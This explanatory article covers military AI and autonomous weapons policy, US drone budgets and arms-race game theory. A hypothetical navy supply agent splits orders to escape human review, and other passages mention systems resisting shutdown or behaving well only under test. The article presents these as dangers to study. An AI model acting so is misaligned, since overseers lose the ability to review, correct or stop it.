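# Military competition in AI and autonomous weapons, and what it means for AI safety

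## What is being compared when people contrast military AI with civilian AI safety work?

Military AI is the use of AI by armed forces. Examples include software that steers a drone onto a tank, programs that search surveillance images for possible targets, and chatbots that draft staff reports. Armed forces develop some of these systems themselves and buy many of them from contractors. Private companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the strongest general-purpose models. These companies, universities and non-profit institutes do most AI safety work, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing accidents, escaping human control or serving harmful ends.

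People discuss military AI and civilian AI safety work together because they worry that rivalry between states might put the most capable AI into the hands of a military before civilian developers have worked out how to control it, and that officers under pressure might not stop to work that out themselves. These discussions often go wrong early because people compare a drone with a chatbot, or a weapons test with research on a model's goals, and treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

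### Weapons and the person at the controls

The US Department of Defense sorts weapons by what a person still has to do after switching them on. Its directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy, which entered service in the late 1980s, fits this definition. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into, and it searches for radar signals. Its crew choose the area and the kind of target, but not the individual radar it hits.

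An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets its crew stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The usual example is the Phalanx gun on US warships, which tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires on them automatically because sailors could not react in time, though they can halt it. This arrangement is called having a human on the loop. Such a weapon is still autonomous under the Directive, but public statements about human oversight tend to be unclear about this.

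A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile guides itself. This keeps a human in the loop, because a person must start each attack. The operator may also select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. But a missile sent to find and hit any tank of a given model would be autonomous, because a whole model is too general to count as a selected target.

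Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how crews use it as well as on its hardware. Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch. The Pentagon treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker turns on. The Pentagon does not require a human in the loop. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the mission. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the core definition had barely changed since 2012. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

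The definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. As A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon that relies on simple tracking, while a remote pilot may fly a drone full of modern software and make every decision to fire.

### Why governments still disagree

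*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how some definitions of autonomous weapons are too broad and others too narrow. Critics say the wording the United States has proposed at the United Nations could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which armed forces have used for generations. (At home, the Pentagon avoids part of this problem by exempting mines from the Directive.) Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations with no human involvement. Hardly any weapon in service fits that definition, so a government that adopts it can call for a ban while giving up almost nothing.

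Most of the bargaining takes place in the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Disputes over single verbs have delayed the group. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) describes a session at which delegates disagreed over whether to include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". Each added verb is one more condition that a weapon must meet, so a longer list may cover fewer weapons. By December 2025 the group had provisionally accepted all three verbs in its *Rolling text* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) called the later draft workable and urged governments not to narrow it.

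Nearly 130 countries agreed on a final text in early September 2026, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). Shortly before the group adopted it, the chair, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because of what it can do, regardless of the purpose for which it was designed. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, by contrast, depends on what a weapon "is intended" to do. The two approaches could classify a missile that locks on after launch differently, because under a capability test, it matters what the missile's seeker would do if a crew fired it into a crowded area.

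The agreement is also weaker than the number of countries suggests. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that its definition was descriptive and created no new legal obligations. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the treaty's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that human control matters but that each state should choose its own form of it. Governments know that any future treaty would cover only the weapons that fit its definition, and they bargain accordingly. The vocabulary is no more settled inside the United States. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its terms because people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

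### Drones, advisers and general-purpose models

Autonomy in a drone or missile is only one part of military AI, and it typically fails by hitting the wrong target. Modern image-recognition models are brittle, meaning their accuracy can fall sharply in conditions their training did not cover, including changes a person would hardly notice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The consequences may be terrible, and a swarm can repeat one error many times. But each drone has a limited range and warhead, and it can only fly and strike.

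Much military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or plans while a person decides. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Pentagon's Project Maven and Israel's Lavender as two such systems in service. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that only recommends a strike, however much weight the recommendation carries. Failures depend on people as well as software, because users often defer to flawed advice, especially when they are short of time or unsure whether they have the authority to overrule it. A person can be formally in the loop and still approve whatever the software recommends. For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply extra oversight to any military system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person makes the final decision.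 Their rule would cover many systems that recommend targets, but not the old Harpy.

Military AI may also move from advising to acting. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then go from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"). The doctrine describes a possible future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

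Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. One model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and plan a supply route, and its developers do not know in advance everything that users will ask of it. The Trump administration wants national security agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These models have the faults of chatbots, such as confidently making things up, in settings where a mistake can kill. Unlike a homing drone, a system that can write code, use computer networks and pursue a task over many steps could also act against the people in charge of it if it were capable enough and had the wrong aims. Researchers who worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, mostly have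 this sort of AI in mind.

In practice the categories overlap. A system that recommends targets may contain a general-purpose model, and the Pentagon's plan for a network of AI agents to help commanders suggests a move in that direction. The distinction is still useful because a safeguard for one kind of system may do nothing for another. A better image classifier will not stop an officer from approving recommendations out of habit, and neither a better classifier nor a more careful officer affects whether a general-purpose model has the aims its developers wanted.

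### Two meanings of safety

An engineer who calls a system safe means, roughly, that it meets its specification under the conditions its designers expected, and that its failures are rare and tolerable. Weapons testers work in this tradition. The Department of Defense defines failure as a loss of intended function or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", with causes that include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human mistakes. The accident it most wants to prevent is the unintended engagement, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. Testers try to reduce that risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The Department's directive states that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

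AI safety researchers want all of this and more, because of how developers make modern models. Developers train a frontier model on very large amounts of data and reinforce the responses they prefer, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so there is no complete specification to test it against. What the model has learned to pursue may match their wishes only in situations like those in training. Researchers therefore work on alignment, getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and on keeping it correctable, so that people can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. They do not assume a system will stay correctable, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being turned off before the goal is reached. A model that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test.

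Suppose a navy uses an AI agent to keep its ships supplied. The agent passes every trial. In service, it learns that human review slows deliveries and starts splitting orders into batches small enough to escape review. The ships get their spare parts on time, and nothing has broken. An engineer might fairly say that the specification left something out. A safety researcher would reply that every specification for a system this flexible will leave something out, so the agent has to care about staying under review even where the specification doesn't require it.

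The two traditions partly overlap. Pentagon testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An off switch is a good safeguard if the system won't try to prevent its use, which is a reasonable assumption about a drone but a much less reasonable one about a system that can plan around its operators.

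Reliability and obedience do not make a weapon's use lawful. A drone that does exactly what its commander wants is reliable, and in a narrow sense aligned, even if the commander has ordered it to hit a hospital. International humanitarian law separately requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Civilian AI safety work usually also covers misuse, but a military customer may see a restriction that a company intends as protection against misuse as interference with lawful orders.

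### The argument as three claims

With the terms fixed, the worry breaks down into a chain:

1. States compete over military AI hard enough to change how fast they build it and how much risk they accept.
2. That competition carries a military to advanced AI before civilian developers get there.
3. A military that got there first would neglect the work needed to keep such a system aligned and correctable.

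Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. States might compete fiercely over cheap drones and hardly at all over frontier models, and people dispute whether the present build-up counts as a race. Even if states do race, their armed forces may end up as customers of private companies, as the White House's plan to adapt the best commercial technology suggests. And a military with the most advanced system might keep it under tight control, since commanders have strong reasons to dislike weapons that ignore orders. The White House plan also calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", though an instruction is weak evidence of what agencies will do when they are in a hurry.

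The conclusion needs all three claims, so its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. For example, hypothetical chances of 80, 30 and 50 per cent would give 12 per cent. The three chances shouldn't be estimated in isolation, because pressure severe enough to push a military past the leading companies would probably also tempt it to cut testing. The third figure should therefore be higher than it would be for a military under little pressure. Even if the total is low, competition could still be harmful, because governments could hurry civilian developers into taking risks without any military ever taking the lead.

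The chain of reasoning also depends on its terms keeping the same meaning at each step. Large orders for drones are good evidence of competition in weapons, but they tell us little about who will build the most capable general-purpose model. A military's record in testing missiles shows how seriously it takes engineering safety, but it is only indirect evidence of whether that military would notice that a very capable planning system had learned the wrong goal.

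## Are states in an arms race over autonomous weapons?

People usually put the first claim in that chain more simply, by saying that there is an AI arms race. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned of one in an open letter that called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The question, they wrote, was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and they thought a race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. More than 20,000 people had signed by early 2017, according to Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*

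Conn also interviewed Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, about a related principle that states should avoid such a race. Weld hoped they would, but he pointed out that a race involves at least two sides, and each can insist that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that the trouble would end if the other side relaxed. Judging whether either side is right first requires a definition of an arms race.

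### What would count as a race

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or computer networks than to a missile, and argued that countries may race to adopt it throughout their economies without racing to build weapons.

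To judge the military part, he used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth had to come from military competition between the countries rather than from domestic politics, and the countries needed roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put ordinary growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. The standard examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War.

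Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably had comparable capabilities and linked policies, but he thought their spending on AI was too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wallace's test is about growth and a share of one year's budget does not measure growth. A programme can double every year and still be under 1 per cent of a very large total. Scharre himself called such estimates crude, because nobody can count AI systems like ships. Conn reported that the Pentagon had asked for $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget, more than twice the Bloomberg estimate for 2020. The gap probably reflects different definitions of "AI spending"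 more than a fall in spending.

Scharre worried that armed forces that believed they were in a race would field systems before they had finished testing them. His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 US service members. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The Osprey is good evidence that a hurried military will skip tests, but only indirect evidence that rivalry makes it hurry, because no foreign rival had set the deadline. Scharre still advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", since a rival that believed it was in one might take shortcuts too.

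### The American budget in 2026

Scharre wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before the Pentagon turned to cheap drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is at the centre of that shift. In late 2025 it took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy drones cheap enough to lose. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026).

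Some of that jump comes from moving drone funding from other Pentagon offices into one. For 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The 2027 request for drones and counter-drone weapons was more than $70 billion, so the wider category would grow a little more than fourfold. That is still far above what Wallace would have called normal. But the money would also buy drone airframes and equipment for moving supplies under attack, and the total includes remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

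Congress has not approved any of the DAWG request. All but $1 billion of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation was no longer an option and said the administration was looking at "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

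Lawmakers writing the ordinary spending bills have offered much less. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion, but does not make clear whether this is on top of the $1 billion the administration wanted in the regular budget. Neither bill is law. By 30 November Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills, and a stopgap measure was keeping most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

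| Spending | Amount | Total it belongs to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI research and development, 2020 (estimate) | $5 billion | over $700 billion | 0.7% |
| DAWG, 2026, enacted | $0.23 billion | $1.01 trillion | 0.02% |
| DAWG, 2027, requested | $54.6 billion | $1.45 trillion | 3.8% |
| DAWG, 2027, House committee bill | $1 billion | $1.1 trillion | 0.09% |
| DAWG, 2027, Senate committee bill | $3 billion | $1.07 trillion | 0.3% |

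The first row counts AI research across the Pentagon, while the others count only one office, so the shares are not directly comparable. The enacted figure for DAWG may also be too low. DAWG's director told senators that the group was using reconciliation money (Marks 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*), and it is unclear whether the $225.9 million includes it. Even so, Scharre's argument from budget share would fail if Congress granted the request, but would hold comfortably under either committee's bill.

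Whether the whole defence budget crosses Wallace's threshold also depends on the reconciliation money. The Congressional Research Service puts the full request at 44 per cent above the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026. If Congress approved only the regular part of the request, the increase would be about 9 per cent before adjusting for inflation, just short of the threshold. Much of either increase has little to do with autonomy. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the reconciliation request included $113 billion for the defence industry's factories and capacity, and $47 billion for munitions after a war with Iran ran down American stocks.

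Wallace also required the growth to come from rivalry and to happen on both sides at once. President Trump gave some evidence of rivalry in December, when he justified the $1.5 trillion defence budget by the pace at which China and other countries were developing, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*. The data on China's side are mostly missing. Some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States does, but they are estimating the level of spending, and Wallace's test requires its growth rate. Nobody can complete the test while China's figures stay secret.

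### What armed forces have announced and what they have fielded

In September 2025 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un watched Chinese forces in Beijing display drones designed to fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American combat drone programme was behind China's, and they thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones, according to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The report relied on unnamed defence and intelligence officials.

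Observers can learn very little about an aircraft's software by seeing it on a parade ground. A drone that can fly in formation without a pilot may still be unable to select and attack a target by itself. US officials said that China was developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input, but that is a claim about research. The difference between flying together and attacking was easier to see in 2016, when a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai, but the attack on a missile launcher was shown in an animated film.

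Russia's autonomous weapons have lagged behind its plans. In 2014 its military planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of combat power autonomous by 2025. Four years later Russia tested an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria that lost its signal and missed its targets. The Lancet, a loitering munition, is better evidence of progress. Human pilots originally flew it, and Russia has since added autonomous targeting features. US officials say that Russia is also building Lancets that can circle and pick targets themselves. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon like the Harpy, but it could also attack targets other than radars.

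The United States has also delivered less than it promised. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). A Defense One commentary, *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), reports that the chosen drones had technical faults and cost too much to build in quantity, and that many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Replicator also failed to obtain software that could command large swarms of different drones. The commentary casts doubt on whether an office that managed $225 million one year could oversee $54.6 billion the next, though the administration's plan would have given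 the office up to five years to commit most of the money.

Autonomous Warfare Command is at an even earlier stage, consisting so far of a mission statement and a planning team. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The Pentagon has 11 such top-level commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Defense Daily described support for it in the annual defence policy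 bill as tenuous. The officials in charge have noted that Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

Ukraine is where armed forces use drones on the largest scale, and where readers can most easily mistake them for autonomous weapons. By one estimate, drones of all kinds, not only autonomous ones, account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Ukrainian forces began with hobbyist racing drones, which eventually became more lethal than artillery, but the Times report says that these gained autonomous capabilities only "in some cases". The boats it describes in Ukraine's campaign against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea are remote-controlled.

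Even "autonomous capabilities" can mean several things. If jamming cuts the signal, the software may only keep a drone on course towards a tank its pilot has already picked, which makes the drone semi-autonomous, like the Javelin. Or the software may find the tank itself. The two drones might look identical in wreckage or in footage of a strike. The casualty estimate shows that cheap drones have changed the war, which gives other armed forces a good reason to want them, but it does not measure how often a machine chose whom to kill.

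### How one side's defence becomes the other's threat

Scharre preferred to call the rivalry a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis described this problem in 1978. It can arise without hostile intentions or enormous budgets.

The Beijing parade shows how it works. Suppose Chinese planners wanted escort drones to defend their coast while risking fewer pilots. The same aircraft could accompany an attack on Taiwan or on an American base. US officials can see neither the planners' intentions nor the drones' software, so the cautious course is to plan for an attack. US officials therefore pressed domestic companies to do more, and by March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence company, was producing a similar-looking drone, the Fury, at a factory in Ohio. Production began three months ahead of schedule,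 in part to close the gap with China, according to a defence official. Chinese planners now have to worry about American drones whose software they cannot inspect either. If they speed up in turn, both countries will have spent more and neither will be safer than before the parade.

There is good evidence for the American half of this sequence, but the last step, a Chinese response to the Fury, is a prediction. The sequence also did not start in Beijing, since Hicks had presented Replicator in 2023 as a way to overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. Each government can point to something the other did earlier, which is the difficulty Weld described.

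Russia plays a similar part in American thinking. In March 2026 Marks told the Senate Armed Services Committee about Rubicon, a Russian drone unit with its own funding, procurement and training, and said that adversaries' progress demanded "an immediate and sustained response". He admired the unit's organisation as much as its equipment. Six months later Hegseth announced a command to bring together the Pentagon's scattered drone efforts. His stated reason was that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's processes, so the command's resemblance to Rubicon may be a coincidence, but Marks had publicly argued for copying the unit.

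Rivalry is also part of the debate over rules. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of the subcommittee, said that DAWG's growth and AI-driven targeting were moving at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, agreed that the directive needed updating, partly because of "what's possible by the adversary" and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition affects how much risk a government will accept, but it is not conclusive, because an update could tighten some rules while loosening others. Michael's examples were systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, where waiting for a person has obvious drawbacks.

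Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that it can deter an attack, and that arming may be sensible even when the rival is sure to arm in response. If American drones persuaded China not to invade Taiwan, for example, they would be worth the money. The security dilemma is harmful when the rival's response cancels the gain, or when the new weapons change war in a way that hurts everyone.

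Scharre's example of the latter is speed. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its rivals let machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". An armed force that waits for human approval might lose to one that does not, so each has a reason to remove people from more decisions. Eventually fighting could escalate before political leaders understood what was happening, or continue after they wanted it to stop. Automated trading has produced similar spirals on stock exchanges, but regulators can halt a market until traders catch up, and no authority can do the same to two armies. Deleting an approval step costs almost nothing, so a contest in speed could become intense without appearing in any budget, and it would not count as an arms race under Wallace's definition.

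### A contest over adoption

If AI resembles electricity, the advantage should go to whoever uses it most widely and effectively. Scharre illustrated this with the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late, and economic strength became military strength. He expected the larger gains from AI to come through the civilian economy as well. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, also compared AI to electricity, telling the Times that nobody talks about "an electricity arms race".

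The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well. Replicator found drones to buy but had trouble making them work with existing command systems. DAWG's staff spend their time with companies testing software to coordinate drones, and a Pentagon official described the group as a "pathfinder" for technology that others develop. Marks told senators that the advantage came from organising forces to use the technology, and that possessing it was not enough. The basic tools are spreading to countries such as Turkey and Pakistan, so inventing them first may not provide a lead for long. On this account, the size of the DAWG request is a weaker measure of American strength than whether a battalion can repair its drones, update them and use them in bad weather.

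But a contest over adoption can still be dangerous. Armed forces may be slow to adopt a technology and then rush the steps that keep it safe. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the department's top weapons buyer, called that decision "acquisition malpractice". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 budget, said that drones were evolving over weeks rather than years, and in January Hegseth had told every branch to adopt AI and "accelerate like hell". When a weapon's software changes every few weeks, somebody has to decide after each change how many of the old tests to run again, and the units waiting for the update will usually want to repeat only a few.

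## How can competition make developers accept more risk?

A unit that repeats only a few tests after a software update may be careless, or its officers may understand the danger and accept it because they expect the enemy to update first. Game theorists have tried to work out when a well-informed developer would make that choice. Much of their work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model applies equally to companies, laboratories and armies.

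### A race that rewards corner-cutting

In the model, n teams race to build this AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and only that team builds its AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

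A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so recklessness seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on recklessness.

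The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to real AI research, where organisations know how much money and staff they have but not how hard the problem is. Because all the teams are in the same position, the solution is a level of safety that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

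Suppose every team has chosen s, and one of them considers trimming its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The number of rivals cancels out: with more of them there are more teams to overtake, but overtaking any one is less likely to put it in first place.
- Each extra win is worth se. The team's own win is worth s, the chance that its AI is safe, and the rival's win that it replaces was worth s(1 − e).
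- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n.

The team stops trimming when the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. This gives

s = μ/(ne)

or 1 if the formula comes to more than 1, which is the result in the paper. Safety falls as more teams join, as they come to dislike each other more, or as corner-cutting counts for more. It does not usually fall to zero, because each cut makes the prize itself more likely to end in disaster, and at some point it is no longer worth cheating for.

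The n teams would all be better off if everyone had stayed at full safety, since each would still have the same 1/n chance of winning. But a team that returns to full safety by itself loses much of its chance to the others.

### Cautious and hostile teams

The table gives this reference's own calculations from the model for two teams and μ = 1. A cautious team has an enmity of 0.5 and a hostile team has an enmity of 1.

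| Teams | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two cautious teams | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| Two hostile teams | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| One of each | cautious 0.78, hostile 0.68 | 28% |

The first two rows come from the formula. The third needs a separate calculation because the teams no longer choose the same level of safety. If the cautious team's safety is s and the hostile team's is t, the cautious team wins with probability (1 − s + t)²/2. Balancing gain against loss for each team, as before, gives s = (1 + 2t)/3 and 7t² + 16t = 14, so t is about 0.68 and s about 0.78. The hostile team wins about 60 per cent of the time.

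The cautious team gives up more than a fifth of its precautions, although its values are the same as in the first row. It causes nearly a third of the total risk, because it wins two races in five and is no longer fully safe when it wins. The hostile team is more careful than it would be against a team like itself, because it expects to win more often than not and so has more to lose from a disaster it causes.

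The cautious team would do better if it could bind itself publicly to full safety before the hostile team chose its own level. The hostile team would then win two races in three, which would let it raise its safety to about 0.82 and cut the risk to about 12 per cent. The cautious team would win less often, but its expected payoff would rise from about 0.52 to 0.61. A rule binding both teams to full safety would be better still, because it would remove the risk altogether. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar pattern in a model of competing AI companies. When one company slowed down, its rivals slowed only part of the way, and the industry got only part of the safety that a common rule would have provided.

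### Is the hostile team a military?

To some extent, the hostile team resembles a military and the cautious one a civilian developer. Armed forces exist largely to stop rivals from winning, and an officer may well find a rival's success harder to accept than a company scientist would.

But an organisation can have a lot of enmity towards one rival and little towards another. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also point out that enmity depends on what the technology would do for the winner. A state has little reason to cut corners on its next fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because losing that contest changes little. An air force could therefore be the cautious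 team in a contest over drones and the hostile team in a race to AGI. A company could also be the hostile team if its managers believed a competitor's success would ruin it.

The number e also combines hostility toward a rival with fear of disaster, because the model fixes the value of a disaster at 0. Suppose a general values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a disaster at −1. Defeat is then halfway between disaster and victory, so rescaling these values to the model's range of 0 to 1 makes e equal to 0.5. A general with these values behaves exactly like the cautious team, even one who loathes the enemy. A military can be assumed to have a higher e than a civilian developer only if it fears disaster less, relative to defeat, and whether real armed forces do is an empirical question.

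Two later papers take opposite views on whether leaders consider defeat or catastrophe worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every economically important field. The model assumes that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, both would prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on trust. If they fear it less still, they race. In another case, the leading state pauses and the one behind takes the opportunity to race.

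*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of disaster, however large, need not deter everyone. If leaders regard coming second as infinitely bad, it is rational for them to dismantle safeguards. In the original model, such leaders have an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out. Roussel and his co-authors cite surveys and open letters suggesting that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of these record the views of scientists and the public, who would not be making the decision.

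Even where the military reading is fair, people may wrongly conclude from it that only the military becomes dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar result for types of government. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and they find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

### What rivals know about each other

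Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, the weak teams take more risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap between the top two. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety lower than the leader's by more than the gap. If the gap is small, this can be worthwhile, so the leader cuts its own safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by overtaking. The leader's safety ends up at the gap divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1.

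The paper's formulas give these risks for the two-team example, again with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Both cautious (e = 0.5) | Both hostile (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest of the three information conditions in this model. If teams know about themselves, the effect of also knowing about each other depends on enmity. Open information is safer than secrecy for the cautious pair. For the hostile pair, the two are equally bad here, and open information becomes more dangerous than secrecy once μ is above 1.

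The highest score always wins in this model, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a higher score only improves a state's chances of winning. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, open information was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above 6 on their scale, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races openness was safer, because a state that could see it was far behind stopped cutting corners. They conclude that openness is better early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and secrecy may be better near the end of the race.

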